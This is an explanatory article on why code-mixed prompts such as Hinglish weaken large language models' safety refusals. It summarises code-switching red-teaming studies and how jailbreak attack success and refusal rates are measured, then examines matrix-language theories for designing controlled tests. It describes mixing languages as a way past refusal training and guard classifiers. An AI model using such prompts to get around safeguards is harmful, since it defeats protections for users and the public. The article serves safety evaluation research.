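# Why code-mixed prompts weaken safety behaviour and what linguistics predicts about it

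## Code-mixing, refusal and how refusal is measured

Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or utterance. Many bilingual people routinely speak this way, as in Hinglish (Hindi and English) and Spanglish (Spanish and English). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can usually follow such sentences. Developers also train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but that training seems to work less well on mixed sentences than on plain English. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) found in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* that the same harmful requests produced unsafe answers more often in mixed languages than in English.

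It is less clear what about code-mixing weakens refusal. In a mixed sentence, one language, which linguists call the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar, and the other supplies words that the speaker inserts into it.

| Version | Request | Grammar | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Tell me an easy way to clean this window. | English | English |
| Hindi | Mujhe is khidki ko saaf karne ka aasaan tareeka batao. | Hindi | Hindi |
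| Mix with Hindi grammar | Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy tareeka batao. | Hindi | mostly English |
| Mix with English grammar | Tell me an aasaan tareeka to clean this khidki. | English | mostly Hindi |

All four versions ask for the same thing. If the request were harmful, a model's recognition of the harm might depend on which language supplies the grammar and which supplies the content words (the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry the main meaning). Comparing the two mixed versions would help test this, because both contain Hindi and English but with the roles swapped. If a model refused one and answered the other, it would be responding to something more than the presence of two languages.

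### What counts as code-mixing

Researchers define "code-switching" and "code-mixing" differently. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) uses "code-switching" for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within a sentence. Yoo and colleagues, however, use "code-switching" for prompts that mix languages within a sentence. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a paper's terminology how its prompts combine languages.

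When a writer switches languages between sentences, each sentence keeps its own complete grammar. In "This window is dirty. Mujhe ise saaf karna hai" (I need to clean it), the model can read the second sentence as ordinary Hindi.

Borrowing is harder to separate from mixing. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (2026) sets out the usual criteria. An established borrowing has taken on the sounds and endings of its new language, occurs often and tends to appear in dictionaries, while a switch is spontaneous and keeps the structure of the language it came from. Hindi has borrowed *film*, for example, and gives it a Hindi plural, *filmein*. The status of *window* in the table is more debatable. The distinction matters for experiments because a prompt full of established English loans may be close to plain Hindi for a Hindi speaker, and perhaps for a model.

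Full translation, as in the all-Hindi version, changes the grammar and all the content words together, so if refusals drop after translation, researchers cannot tell which change was responsible. Romanised spelling changes neither. The Hindi request above would normally appear in Devanagari, as मुझे इस खिड़की को साफ़ करने का आसान तरीका बताओ, which is the same sentence. But online, romanised spelling and mixing often occur together. Gupta and colleagues point out that romanised spelling varies a great deal between writers, which complicates the step in which a model cuts text into small units before processing it. An experiment that compares plain English with romanised Hinglish changes the spelling conventions as well as the languages.

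### Who mixes languages, and where

*Latinos' Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language* (Mora and Lopez, 2023) reports that 63% of Hispanic adults in the United States speak Spanglish at least sometimes, based on an August 2022 survey of 3,029 people. In *MMT* (2023), a collection of Indian social media posts, human annotators found mixed languages in 11.45% of the tweets they labelled. Twitter's language detector tagged most of the Hinglish tweets as English or Hindi, so automatic counts probably miss a lot of mixing.

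English is usually the language that speakers insert. It was the inserted language in 85.6% of the data in *CS-YODAS* (2026), a collection of mixed speech from real-world recordings, although the collection's estimated precision is only about 70%.

Whether people write to chatbots this way is less certain. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. The students changed language between messages but rarely mixed languages within one, and they mostly used English. Such short conversations in a study are limited evidence of anyone's habits, and mixed messages do appear in real logs. *OLA* (2026), a study of the language in which models reply, draws on 335 Korean–English conversations from a public archive of chatbot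 use. Only 45 of them stated which language the answer should be in, so most of these users apparently expected the chatbot to manage without being told.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model learns its languages and learns to refuse at different stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Little of that text mixes languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that bilingual documents made up about 2% of a web collection in English, German, Spanish and French. The paper classed 72% of those documents as code-switching, but that category includes forum discussions and articles with foreign quotations, so sentences that mix languages must be rarer still.

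Shao and colleagues then trained small models without any of the bilingual documents. The average BLEU score for translation, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8, but scores on understanding and reasoning tasks moved by at most 4%. A model can evidently learn a good deal about several languages from monolingual documents, which may be why models can process mixed sentences at all.

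After pretraining alone, a model will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it learns to reply. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals, or shifts the model towards the candidate answers that people or other models judge safer. The model has to generalise from these examples to wordings they didn't contain.

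That is why the language of the examples matters. Gupta and colleagues describe current safeguards as aligned on English data and brittle against mixed prompts, and Yoo and colleagues suspect that uneven coverage of languages in the safety data caused the weakness they found. Neither group measured how much of the data was in each language. Developers seldom publish a full breakdown, so the common claim that safety training is mostly in English is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference.

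Many services also run a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), gives the example of WildGuard, a retrained version of Mistral-7B that detects both harmful text and refusals. A guard has its own training data and its own weaknesses. When a commercial chatbot declines a code-mixed request, an outside tester often cannot tell whether the chat model or a guard caused the refusal.

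### Refusal rate, attack success rate and comprehension

Safety experiments send a model a set of harmful requests and classify its responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Unsafe compliance is a response that supplies usable harmful content. A single response can count as both. Yoo and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase, and judged its harmfulness separately. On English prompts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a refusal rate of 99.18% and gave unsafe responses in 13.65% of cases. Those figures add up to almost 113%, so at least an eighth of the responses must have contained both a refusal phrase and unsafe material.

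The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that count as producing an unsafe response. The trouble lies in the word "count". Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found no standard definition of success across the studies they drew on. Some researchers accept any response without an explicit refusal, others want a substantive attempt to answer, and others want a response that achieves the harmful aim. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the measure in a general form:

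ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of requests, qᵢ is the i-th request, yᵢₜ is the model's response to it on attempt t, K is the maximum number of attempts, and J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for success. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

Both K and J can change the result greatly. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, with no change in the model or the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues' results show the effect of J. They translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages (languages with little text in the training data of current models) and tried them on three small models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase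 as a success, gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. For the same attack, a judge model gave 2.7%, using a rubric that scores how specific and convincing the answer is and gives refusals zero. The researchers then read 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The prompts in this study were fully translated, but a mixed prompt could have the same effect.

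A comprehension score helps to catch such cases. Yoo and colleagues scored a response 1 if it was relevant to what the user wanted, and 0 if it was random, misread the prompt, repeated it, or just remarked on its languages. GPT-4o's comprehension fell from 89.05% in English to 67.22% on mixed prompts, which combined almost eight languages on average, far more than an ordinary bilingual sentence. On the mixed prompts, the refusal rate was 54.18% and the attack success rate was 26.03%. These add up to about 80%, so at least about a fifth of the responses were neither refusals nor unsafe, and the fall in refusals alone would overstate the harm.

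To illustrate the problem with invented counts, suppose a model receives 100 harmful code-mixed requests, once each, and a careful reader sorts the responses.

| What the response does | Count |
|---|---|
| Declines and gives nothing harmful | 50 |
| Opens with a refusal phrase, then gives usable harmful detail | 8 |
| Gives usable harmful detail without refusing | 12 |
| Goes along with the request but stays vague | 10 |
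| Translates the request or answers a different question | 20 |

Different counting rules turn these 100 responses into quite different results.

| Measure and rule | Responses it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: any refusal phrase | 50 + 8 | 58% |
| Refusal rate: declines throughout | 50 | 50% |
| Attack success: no refusal phrase | 12 + 10 + 20 | 42% |
| Attack success: any real attempt to help | 8 + 12 + 10 | 30% |
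| Attack success: usable harmful content | 8 + 12 | 20% |
| Attack success: usable harmful content and no refusal phrase | 12 | 12% |
| Comprehension: response addresses the request | 50 + 8 + 12 + 10 | 80% |

Suppose that the English versions of the same requests had produced 80 clean refusals and 20 usable harmful answers. Measured by refusal phrases, the refusal rate falls from 80% in English to 58% in the mix, but unsafe compliance is 20% in both. One team could therefore report a serious loss of safety while another reported none from the same outputs. If we count only the requests that the model understood, 20 of the 80 responses in the mix are harmful, or 25%, compared with 20% in English. This suggests some weakening, which the overall rate missed because it included the misread requests. This correction is still imperfect, because the requests a model understands may differ in other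 ways from the ones it misreads.

The vague responses are the hardest to classify. To handle them, Maple and colleagues give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. A response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it scores low on acceptance and high on help, a difference that a single safe-or-unsafe label would not show.

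### Understanding, recognising harm and refusing

These counts depend on three separate abilities. The model has to work out what the request asks for, register internally that the request is harmful (harm recognition), and decline. Code-mixing could interfere with any of them.

Models can misunderstand code-mixed text even when the request is harmless. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested question answering in 16 mixed language pairs, in original scripts and in transliteration, and reported an average performance drop of about 11%. Heavier mixing was associated with somewhat more robust performance, so extra foreign words don't always make a sentence harder. When a model misunderstands a harmful request, it is likely to give an irrelevant answer, which keyword matching would record as a successful attack.

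If the model understands the request but does not recognise the harm, it will probably answer as it would answer a harmless question. Its answer may look exactly the same if it recognises the harm and complies anyway. A warning in the middle of a harmful answer suggests that the model recognised the harm, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that it did not. Distinguishing these two failures requires evidence beyond the response, such as measurements of the model's internal activity.

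A refusal also doesn't necessarily show that a model recognised harm. In the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the plain requests behind them. The researchers suggest that these models may be robust, but that they may also have failed to interpret the altered prompts or refused them because of their unusual form. A model that refused every Hinglish prompt would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful Hinglish requests without recognising that any of them were harmful. Testers can check for this by pairing each harmful request with a benign one that matches it in structure and length. If the model also refuses a benign request, such as one asking how to clean a window, its refusals of harmful requests in the same form are weak evidence that it recognises harm.

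The same caution applies to the two mixed versions of the window request. If a model refused the harmful counterpart of one but not the other, the cause might be the language that supplies the grammar, or a single Hindi noun that the model could not interpret. The difference is evidence about harm recognition only if tests show that the model interprets both versions about equally well.

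## The language that supplies the grammar and the language that supplies inserted words

To find out whether grammar or inserted words affect refusal, researchers need a rule for deciding which language supplies the grammar. The best-known rule comes from the Matrix Language Frame model, which Carol Myers-Scotton proposed in *Duelling languages* (1993), using examples from African languages. Linguists still argue about the model, and some deny that a mixed sentence needs a matrix language, meaning one language that supplies the grammar.

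### The Matrix Language Frame model

In the model, the matrix language supplies the grammatical frame into which words from the embedded language are inserted. The two principles that identify the matrix language both concern morphemes, the smallest parts of a language that carry meaning or have a grammatical function. *Windows* has two morphemes, *window* and *-s*.

The morpheme order principle holds that the matrix language sets the order of morphemes wherever the two languages mix. The system morpheme principle holds that the matrix language also supplies certain grammatical morphemes, such as the endings that make a verb agree with its subject. Evidence could refute either principle, and the model would fail for any clause that took its morpheme order from one language and its agreement from the other.

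Myers-Scotton (2005), in *Uniform structure*, applies the principles to a Xhosa–English sentence from South Africa meaning "These children need to be treated like human beings". In its verb, *ba-treat-w-e*, English supplies *treat* and Xhosa supplies everything attached to it, including the prefix *ba-*, which agrees with the word for "children". The pieces also follow Xhosa order, so Xhosa is the matrix language even though the main verb is English.

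The end of that sentence, *like human beings*, is in English. In the model, such a phrase is an embedded-language island. It follows the grammar of the embedded language, including the plural *-s* here, but the matrix language still governs where the island can go in the clause.

The matrix language can shape a phrase even when its main words come from another language. A Swahili speaker in Myers-Scotton's data describes a red car as *Datsun ya red*, literally "Datsun of red", which is how Swahili builds such phrases. The English form, *red Datsun*, does not occur in her examples where Swahili is the matrix language.

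The model applies to single clauses, and a speaker can change the matrix language between clauses. In the same article, a young Xhosa businesswoman says in a Xhosa clause that she wants to improve the place she comes from, then continues in English a few clauses later. Myers-Scotton considers such changes rare, but a long prompt may still have more than one matrix language, so a single label for the whole prompt could be wrong.

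### Four kinds of morpheme

"Grammatical morpheme" is a broad category, and embedded languages sometimes supply plurals and articles. Myers-Scotton and Janice Jake therefore developed the 4-M model, which sorts morphemes into four kinds. They explain it in a chapter of *Part V Formal models of code-switching*, which also includes a chapter by their critic Jeff MacSwan.

| Kind | What it does | Examples | Source in a mixed phrase |
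|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Carries the main meaning | *window*, *clean* | Either language |
| Early system | Adds meaning to the content word it goes with | plural *-s*, *the*, *up* in *look up* | Usually the matrix language |
| Bridge | Joins smaller phrases into a larger one | *of* in *requirements of the college* | Nearly always the matrix language |
| Outsider | Takes its form from something outside its own phrase | *-s* in *she cleans*, many case endings | The matrix language |

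Only outsider morphemes fall under the system morpheme principle. The kinds of morpheme don't match ordinary word classes. *Across* is a content morpheme in *walked across the street* but an early system morpheme in *comes across as ill-prepared*. Most words like *and* and *but* count as content morphemes, although grammar books usually list them as function words.

The model explains these differences by the order in which people build sentences. A speaker who chooses a noun selects its plural marker at about the same time, because both express something the speaker means. Agreement and case become available only later, when the speaker assembles phrases into a clause. A noun might therefore keep its own plural marker and receive a second one from the matrix language, but a verb should not get two agreement markers. Speakers of Acholi, a Ugandan language, say *lu-civilian-s*, with a plural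 marker at each end. The abstract of *Revisiting the 4-M model*, a later overview, again treats the stage at which a morpheme enters the sentence as critical to which language supplies it.

These stages describe human speech, and a language model reading a prompt may have nothing that corresponds to them. Researchers can therefore use the 4-M model to label the parts of a prompt without being able to predict how a language model will process them.

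The model also covers only "classic" code-switching, in which one language supplies all the abstract grammar of the clause. When both languages supply some of it, Myers-Scotton calls the code-switching "composite", and she accepts that this may be the more common type. The distinction makes the theory harder to refute, because a linguist can reclassify a counterexample as composite. This is less of a problem for experiments, because a researcher can choose requests in which one language clearly supplies the grammar.

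### One request in two grammars

The window request from the previous section can illustrate the principles. With a few changes, each mix has ten words, and the same four content words switch languages between the two versions.

- Hindi grammar: *Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy method batao.*
- English grammar: *Tell me an aasaan tareeka to make this khidki saaf.*

Both ask for an easy way to clean a window. Here is the first, word by word.

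| Word | Language | Meaning or job | Kind of morpheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mujhe* | Hindi | "to me" | Content, in a case form |
| *is* | Hindi | "this" | Early system |
| *window* | English | | Content |
| *ko* | Hindi | Marks *window* as the object | Outsider |
| *clean* | English | | Content |
| *karne* | Hindi | "doing", turns *clean* into a verb | Content, with a Hindi ending |
| *ka* | Hindi | "of" | Bridge |
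| *easy* | English | | Content |
| *method* | English | | Content |
| *batao* | Hindi | "tell" | Content, with an ending that agrees with "you" |

The word order is Hindi: the object comes before *clean karne*, *ko* follows its noun, and the main verb ends the sentence. In English, *tell* would come first and *clean* would come before *this window*. Hindi also supplies the grammar according to the system morpheme principle, since *ko* and the ending of *batao* are both Hindi.

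Published examples have the same construction. Myers-Scotton and Jake cite *merii paatnii saaRii kii choice karegii*, "My wife will choose a saree", in which the English word *choice* combines with the Hindi verb for "do", as *clean* does above. The ending of *karegii* agrees with "my wife". The example also contains *kii*, the feminine form of *ka*. They class *kii* as a bridge, although they describe bridges as having a single form and this one changes with the gender of the noun that follows. Their categories evidently do not fit every word exactly.

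The English version is harder to analyse than it looks.

| Word | Language | Meaning or job | Kind of morpheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tell* | English | | Content |
| *me* | English | | Content |
| *an* | English | | Early system |
| *aasaan* | Hindi | "easy" | Content |
| *tareeka* | Hindi | "method" | Content |
| *to* | English | Links *make* to *tareeka* | Bridge |
| *make* | English | | Content |
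| *this* | English | | Early system |
| *khidki* | Hindi | "window" | Content |
| *saaf* | Hindi | "clean" | Content |

Word order again shows that English supplies the grammar, since *tell* comes first and *make* comes before its object. *Aasaan tareeka* doesn't help, because both languages put the adjective before the noun. The system morpheme principle provides almost no evidence here. Myers-Scotton suggests that English has only two outsider morphemes, the present-tense agreement ending and the regular past tense, and a command contains neither. Rewriting the request as a statement, *She wants an aasaan tareeka to make this khidki saaf*, adds one, the *-s* of *wants*. Many requests to chatbots are commands, so a researcher who relies on agreement alone will often find no evidence in the English-framed version.

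Speakers do put nouns from another language into English frames. Myers-Scotton cites *An abeja bit me*, where *abeja* is Spanish for "bee". Most Hindi–English bilinguals are probably less familiar with Hindi nouns in an English frame than with English nouns in a Hindi frame, so an experiment comparing the two would need speakers to judge whether both sound natural.

### Three rival accounts

Shana Poplack's equivalence constraint, which doesn't assume a matrix language, predicts that speakers tend to switch where the word orders of the two languages match, so that neither grammar is broken. The adjective comes before the noun in English *the white house* but after it in Spanish *la casa blanca*, so a switch between noun and adjective should be unlikely. Her free morpheme constraint adds that speakers don't switch between a word and an ending attached to it, unless the word has taken on the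 sounds of the ending's language.

The first window sentence fits the equivalence constraint poorly. Hindi puts *window* before *clean* and English puts it after, yet the sentence switches back and forth between the languages in that stretch. Poplack could reply that *window* and *clean* are borrowings, which her constraints exempt. That reply is difficult to test in a typed prompt, which lacks the pronunciation that offers some evidence in speech of whether a word is borrowed. *Igbo-English Intrasentential Codeswitching and the Matrix Language Frame model* reports further examples that seem to violate the constraint.

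Pieter Muysken treated insertion as only one of three types of code-mixing. In insertion, speakers put words or phrases from one language into the frame of another, much as Myers-Scotton describes. In alternation, they switch from one grammar to the other partway through a sentence. In congruent lexicalization, the two languages share a grammatical structure, and speakers fill it with words from either. On this view, the idea of a matrix language is useful for insertion but describes the other two types poorly.

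A sentence's type isn't always obvious. *Predicting the presence of a Matrix Language in code-switching* (Bullock, Guzmán and colleagues, 2018) discusses the Hindi–English sentence *Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective* ("Saturday is boring from that perspective"). It could be Hindi with an English island at the end, or a sentence that starts in Hindi and finishes in English. The case for an island weakens as the English stretch gets longer.

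MacSwan raises the most fundamental objection: "Nothing constrains code-switching apart from the requirements of the mixed grammars." He argues that every word brings the grammatical requirements of its own language, and that a mixed sentence is acceptable if it meets them all. A separate rule about matrix languages would only restate the pattern that linguists are trying to explain.

MacSwan's chapter in *Part V Formal models of code-switching* gives two Korean–English examples. In *I ate ceonyek quickly*, the verb is English and the Korean word for "dinner" follows it. In *Na-nun dinner-lul pali meokeotta*, the verb is Korean, so *dinner* comes before it. Myers-Scotton would say that the matrix language changed from English to Korean. For MacSwan, the language of the verb determines where the object goes, so the concept of a matrix language isn't needed to explain the difference.

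The two sides have tested their theories on articles and nouns. In one Spanish–English corpus, Jake, Myers-Scotton and Steven Gross found 161 phrases like *el career fair*, with a Spanish article and an English noun, and none with an English article and a Spanish noun. They attributed this to Spanish being the matrix language. MacSwan attributed it to gender instead. Spanish articles mark gender but can still accommodate English nouns, which don't. English articles can't be used with Spanish nouns because they lack the gender feature those nouns require.

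Myers-Scotton replied that *An abeja bit me* should then be impossible. She also pointed to Italian–Swiss German speech, where Swiss German articles carry more grammatical information than Italian ones because they mark case. By MacSwan's reasoning, speakers should prefer the Swiss German articles, but when Italian was the matrix language, nine of 13 Swiss German nouns had Italian articles. These counterexamples weaken MacSwan's explanation of articles, but 13 nouns are very few, and the evidence for *An abeja* is one Spanish-speaking linguist's report, supported by some examples from fiction.

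Mixed words pose a different problem for MacSwan, who holds that speakers cannot switch languages within a word. Myers-Scotton cites *u-ku-improv-a*, "to improve", which has an English stem and Xhosa affixes. MacSwan can answer that the stem has become phonologically Xhosa. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a word is a switch or a borrowing, which is often unclear even in recorded speech.

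Newer evidence supports the idea that grammar shapes switching, but it does not show which theory is right. In *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) took naturally mixed sentences and made an artificial version of each by changing the language of one word at the switch point. They trained a very small neural network to identify the real sentence using only parts of speech, grammatical relations and language labels, not the words. On German–English, it was correct 79.4% of the time, the same as bilingual people. On eight other language pairs from social media, it scored between 72% and 76% without further training. Sterner and Teufel did not set out to compare theories, and they observe that later data have contradicted every model of code-switching so far.

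Both theories separate the two window sentences in the same way. Myers-Scotton would label them Hindi-framed and English-framed, and MacSwan would say that the verbs governing word order are Hindi in one and English in the other. But if a model refused one version and answered the other, MacSwan could say that the language of the verb might be the cause, without assuming a frame that covers the whole clause. These sentences cannot show which explanation is right, because the language of the verb and the language of the frame always change together.

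### Hard cases

When two languages have similar word order, the morpheme order principle does little to identify the matrix language. *Mi hermano bought some ice cream* ("My brother bought…") follows the order of both Spanish and English. The past-tense verb *bought* still identifies English as the matrix language, with *mi hermano* as a Spanish island. The equivalence constraint also allows this switch, but it allows *Él bought some ice cream* ("He bought…") too, which MacSwan reports as unacceptable. The matrix language model predicts only that embedded pronouns will be rare. MacSwan's chapter explains the contrast better, by relating it to the different grammatical structure of a lone pronoun and a full phrase such as *mi hermano*. Where grammars overlap this much, Muysken's congruent lexicalization may be the most natural description.

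Some clauses have no clear matrix language. Bullock and colleagues quote *I want to be goorukiipaa ni nari-tai*, from a study of Japanese–English speech. The speaker says "I want to be" in English, then "goalkeeper", then "want to become" in Japanese. The sentence has a verb before "goalkeeper", as English requires, and another after it, as Japanese requires. The study's researchers could not determine the matrix language of such utterances, which made up 42% of the clauses in their corpus.

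Myers-Scotton's principles don't yield a single analysis of that sentence. The word orders conflict, so the equivalence constraint should rule the sentence out. MacSwan's approach correctly puts "goalkeeper" on the side that each verb requires, but doesn't obviously explain why one noun can serve two verbs. Alternation fits best, although the label describes the sentence more than it explains it. An experiment on grammar and content words would have to leave out such clauses, and its results might not apply to people who often speak this way.

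The prompts in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* combined almost eight languages on average. A sentence can contain eight languages and still have a clear grammatical frame, as this invented one does: *My Schwester has an aasaan manera of cleaning the finestra in the maison with maji and mydło.* Seven languages supply one content word each (German, Hindi, Spanish, Italian, French, Swahili and Polish). English supplies the word order, the agreement of *has* and the remaining words, so it is the matrix language. If the articles and verb endings also came from different languages, the sentence would have no such frame.

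The other theories become difficult to apply sooner as languages are added. Eight languages make 28 pairs, and applying the equivalence constraint would mean comparing whichever pair meets at each switch. MacSwan's approach would require knowing the grammatical requirements of all eight. All these theories are based on what bilingual people say and accept, and hardly anyone speaks eight languages well enough to judge a prompt that mixes them. A model's behaviour on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about ordinary code-mixing.

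### Why mixing indices cannot answer the question

Studies often describe mixed text with a number instead of a grammatical analysis. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) credits Björn Gambäck and Amitava Das with the first such measure, the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), which they developed on Facebook messages in English mixed with Hindi or Bengali. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, give its formula along with those of two other measures. On a scale of 0 to 100, the CMI is:

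CMI = 100 × (1 − max{wᵢ} / (n − u))

Here wᵢ is the number of words in language i, n is the total number of words, and u is the number of words that belong to no particular language. The formula subtracts the share of words in the most frequent language from 1. A sentence in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 50.

The Multilingual Index, or M-index, measures how evenly the languages are represented:

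M = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / ((k − 1) × Σ pᵢ²)

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of words in language i, and k is the number of languages. The result ranges from 0 for one language to 1 for a perfectly even mix. The Integration Index, or I-index, measures how often the language changes. It is the share of the n − 1 neighbouring word pairs in which the two words are in different languages.

The table gives all three scores for the two window sentences and for a third version, which asks for an easy way to clean living room windows.

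| Sentence | Grammar | Hindi words | English words | CMI | M-index | I-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy method batao.* | Hindi | 6 | 4 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| *Tell me an aasaan tareeka to make this khidki saaf.* | English | 4 | 6 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| *Mujhe living room window cleaning ka ek easy method batao.* | Hindi | 4 | 6 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Each sentence has ten words split 6 to 4, so each has a CMI of 100 × (1 − 6/10) = 40. Knowing which language is more frequent doesn't identify the one that supplies the grammar either. The second and third sentences both have six English words and four Hindi ones, but one has English grammar and the other has Hindi grammar.

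The I-index does separate the sentences, because it measures how often the language changes. In the first sentence, short Hindi words such as *ko* and *karne* come between the English ones, so the language changes six times. In the second it changes three times. A researcher who compared the two sentences would be varying the number of switches as well as the grammar, and the I-index is useful for spotting that. But neither the I-index nor any other formula of this kind can identify the matrix language, because all three scores would stay the same if we swapped the labels "Hindi" and "English" on every word.

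The M-index is most useful when the number of languages varies. The eight-language sentence has 17 words, ten from English and one from each of the other seven languages. Its CMI is 41, almost the same as that of the window sentences, but its M-index is only 0.24 because its words are divided so unevenly among the eight languages.

This limitation affects studies that vary the amount of mixing. In *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built example sentences that were 25%, 50% and 75% English, with the other language as the matrix language throughout. The 25% and 75% sentences both have a CMI of 25, even though only the latter are mostly English.

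### How well software can identify the matrix language

The indices can't identify the matrix language, so a large study needs either another automatic method or many linguists to label sentences by hand. The simplest automatic method is to treat the most frequent language as the matrix language, as Lin and Jurgens do when they analyse the mixed-language reasoning of AI models. That rule would label English as the matrix language of the third window sentence.

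Bullock and colleagues tested three rules for identifying the language that supplies the grammar on 7,879 mixed Spanish–English sentences: choose the language with the most words, the most verbs or the most function words. All three rules gave the same result for only 58% of the sentences. Agreement ranged from 71% in interviews with Texans to 45% in *Killer Crónicas*, a memoir that moves freely between the languages. The memoir's sentence *Anyway, al taxista right away le noté un acentito, not too specific* (roughly, "I noticed the taxi driver's slight accent") has six words in each language, but its only verb and most of its function words are Spanish. Bullock and colleagues conclude that counting words is a good first approximation where insertions are sporadic. It works less well for heavily mixed text, where an experimenter would most want to know which language supplies the grammar.

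Iakovenko and Hain (2024), in *Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech*, implemented Myers-Scotton's principles in software. The first method looks for single inserted words and takes the surrounding language as the matrix language. The second translates a sentence word by word into each language, keeping the original order, and checks which result a small language model assigns a higher probability. The third looks for a language that supplies all the articles, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions.

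The methods were checked against 91 Spanish–English sentences that linguists had labelled by hand. The F1 score penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Method | Share of the Spanish–English corpus it could label | F1 on the hand-labelled sentences it could label | F1 when "unknown" counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language around single insertions | 60% | 100% | 55% |
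| Word order | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Function words | 58% | 93% | 48% |

The high scores apply only to the sentences each method could label, which were probably the easier ones. The linguists had also based their labels on combinations of articles, nouns and adjectives, so the function-word method partly used the same evidence. The first and third methods could label only about a third of the sentences in Mandarin–English speech from Singapore.

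The word-order method did worse partly because English and Spanish have similar word order. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the word-order and function-word methods agreed at 0.31 for Mandarin–English and only 0.09 for Spanish–English. The small language models were also unreliable at identifying correct word order. Given a sentence and up to 20 scrambled versions, they picked the original 60% of the time for the Spanish–English corpus and 37% for the Mandarin–English one.

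Some errors come from simplifying the theory. In *but 我的parents 都没有sponsor 我* ("but my parents didn't sponsor me"), the word order is Mandarin, and the other two methods identified Mandarin as the matrix language. The function-word method identified English because of *but*. Under the 4-M model, *but* would normally be a content morpheme, so it would not indicate the matrix language.

Iakovenko and Hain also found that the language that supplies most of the words in a corpus does not always supply the grammar of its sentences. English made up 66% of the words in the mixed sentences of the Spanish–English corpus, but their methods identified it as the matrix language in only 31% to 45% of the sentences they labelled.

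Building sentences around a chosen frame avoids some of these errors. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), for instance, instructs a model to keep the grammar, word order and most function words of one language and insert content words from another. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* draws on both the matrix language model and the equivalence constraint, even though the two sometimes conflict. A model may not follow such instructions, so someone still has to check its output.

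People seem to use the frame to judge which language a mixed prompt should be answered in. *OLA* built prompts with English grammar and inserted Korean words, and others with the reverse, then asked native speakers which language the answer should be in. One prompt with English grammar was *What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?* (the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise"). *OLA* kept 258 prompts with English grammar and 279 with Korean grammar on which at least two annotators agreed, and treated the language of the grammar as the expected language of the answer.

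The five models tested met that expectation only 61% to 86% of the time. They failed mostly when the grammar was English, and their choice of language varied with the proportion of Korean script and the language of the last word. In a similar test with Chinese words in English sentences, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. Choosing a reply language is a different task from recognising harm, so a model could ignore the frame when choosing a language and still use it when recognising harm. But the link with the last word does reveal a flaw in the window pair as test material, because both sentences end in a Hindi word (*batao* in one and *saaf* in the other) although only one has Hindi grammar.

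## Which words bilingual speakers switch and what that predicts

Bilingual people insert some kinds of words from their other language far more often than others, and nouns most of all. In Hinglish the inserted noun is usually English, so the word that shows what a request is about will often be English even when the grammar is Hindi. This could make a harmful request easier or harder for a model to recognise, depending on which part of the sentence the model relies on.

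### Nouns and compound verbs

For *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text* (2020), Calvillo, Fang and colleagues collected posts about housing, second-hand goods and similar topics from Chinese student forums at three American universities. A typical sentence is 洗衣房在 basement ("The laundry room is in the basement"). In the 1,476 mixed sentences they analysed, writers switched at a noun in 62% of cases, a verb in 23% and another type of word in 15%. The researchers had already excluded proper names and words with no clear Chinese equivalent, so nouns probably made up a larger share of the switches in the original posts.

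The exact share of each word class depends on the method. Bhattacharya (2024), in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, reanalysed the same corpus by classifying the English words themselves, after setting aside about a quarter of them as jargon. Nouns were still the most common, but verbs were now less common than the "other" group. Many insertions are also longer than one word, with a median of two words in these posts and three in a collection of Mandarin–English conversations.

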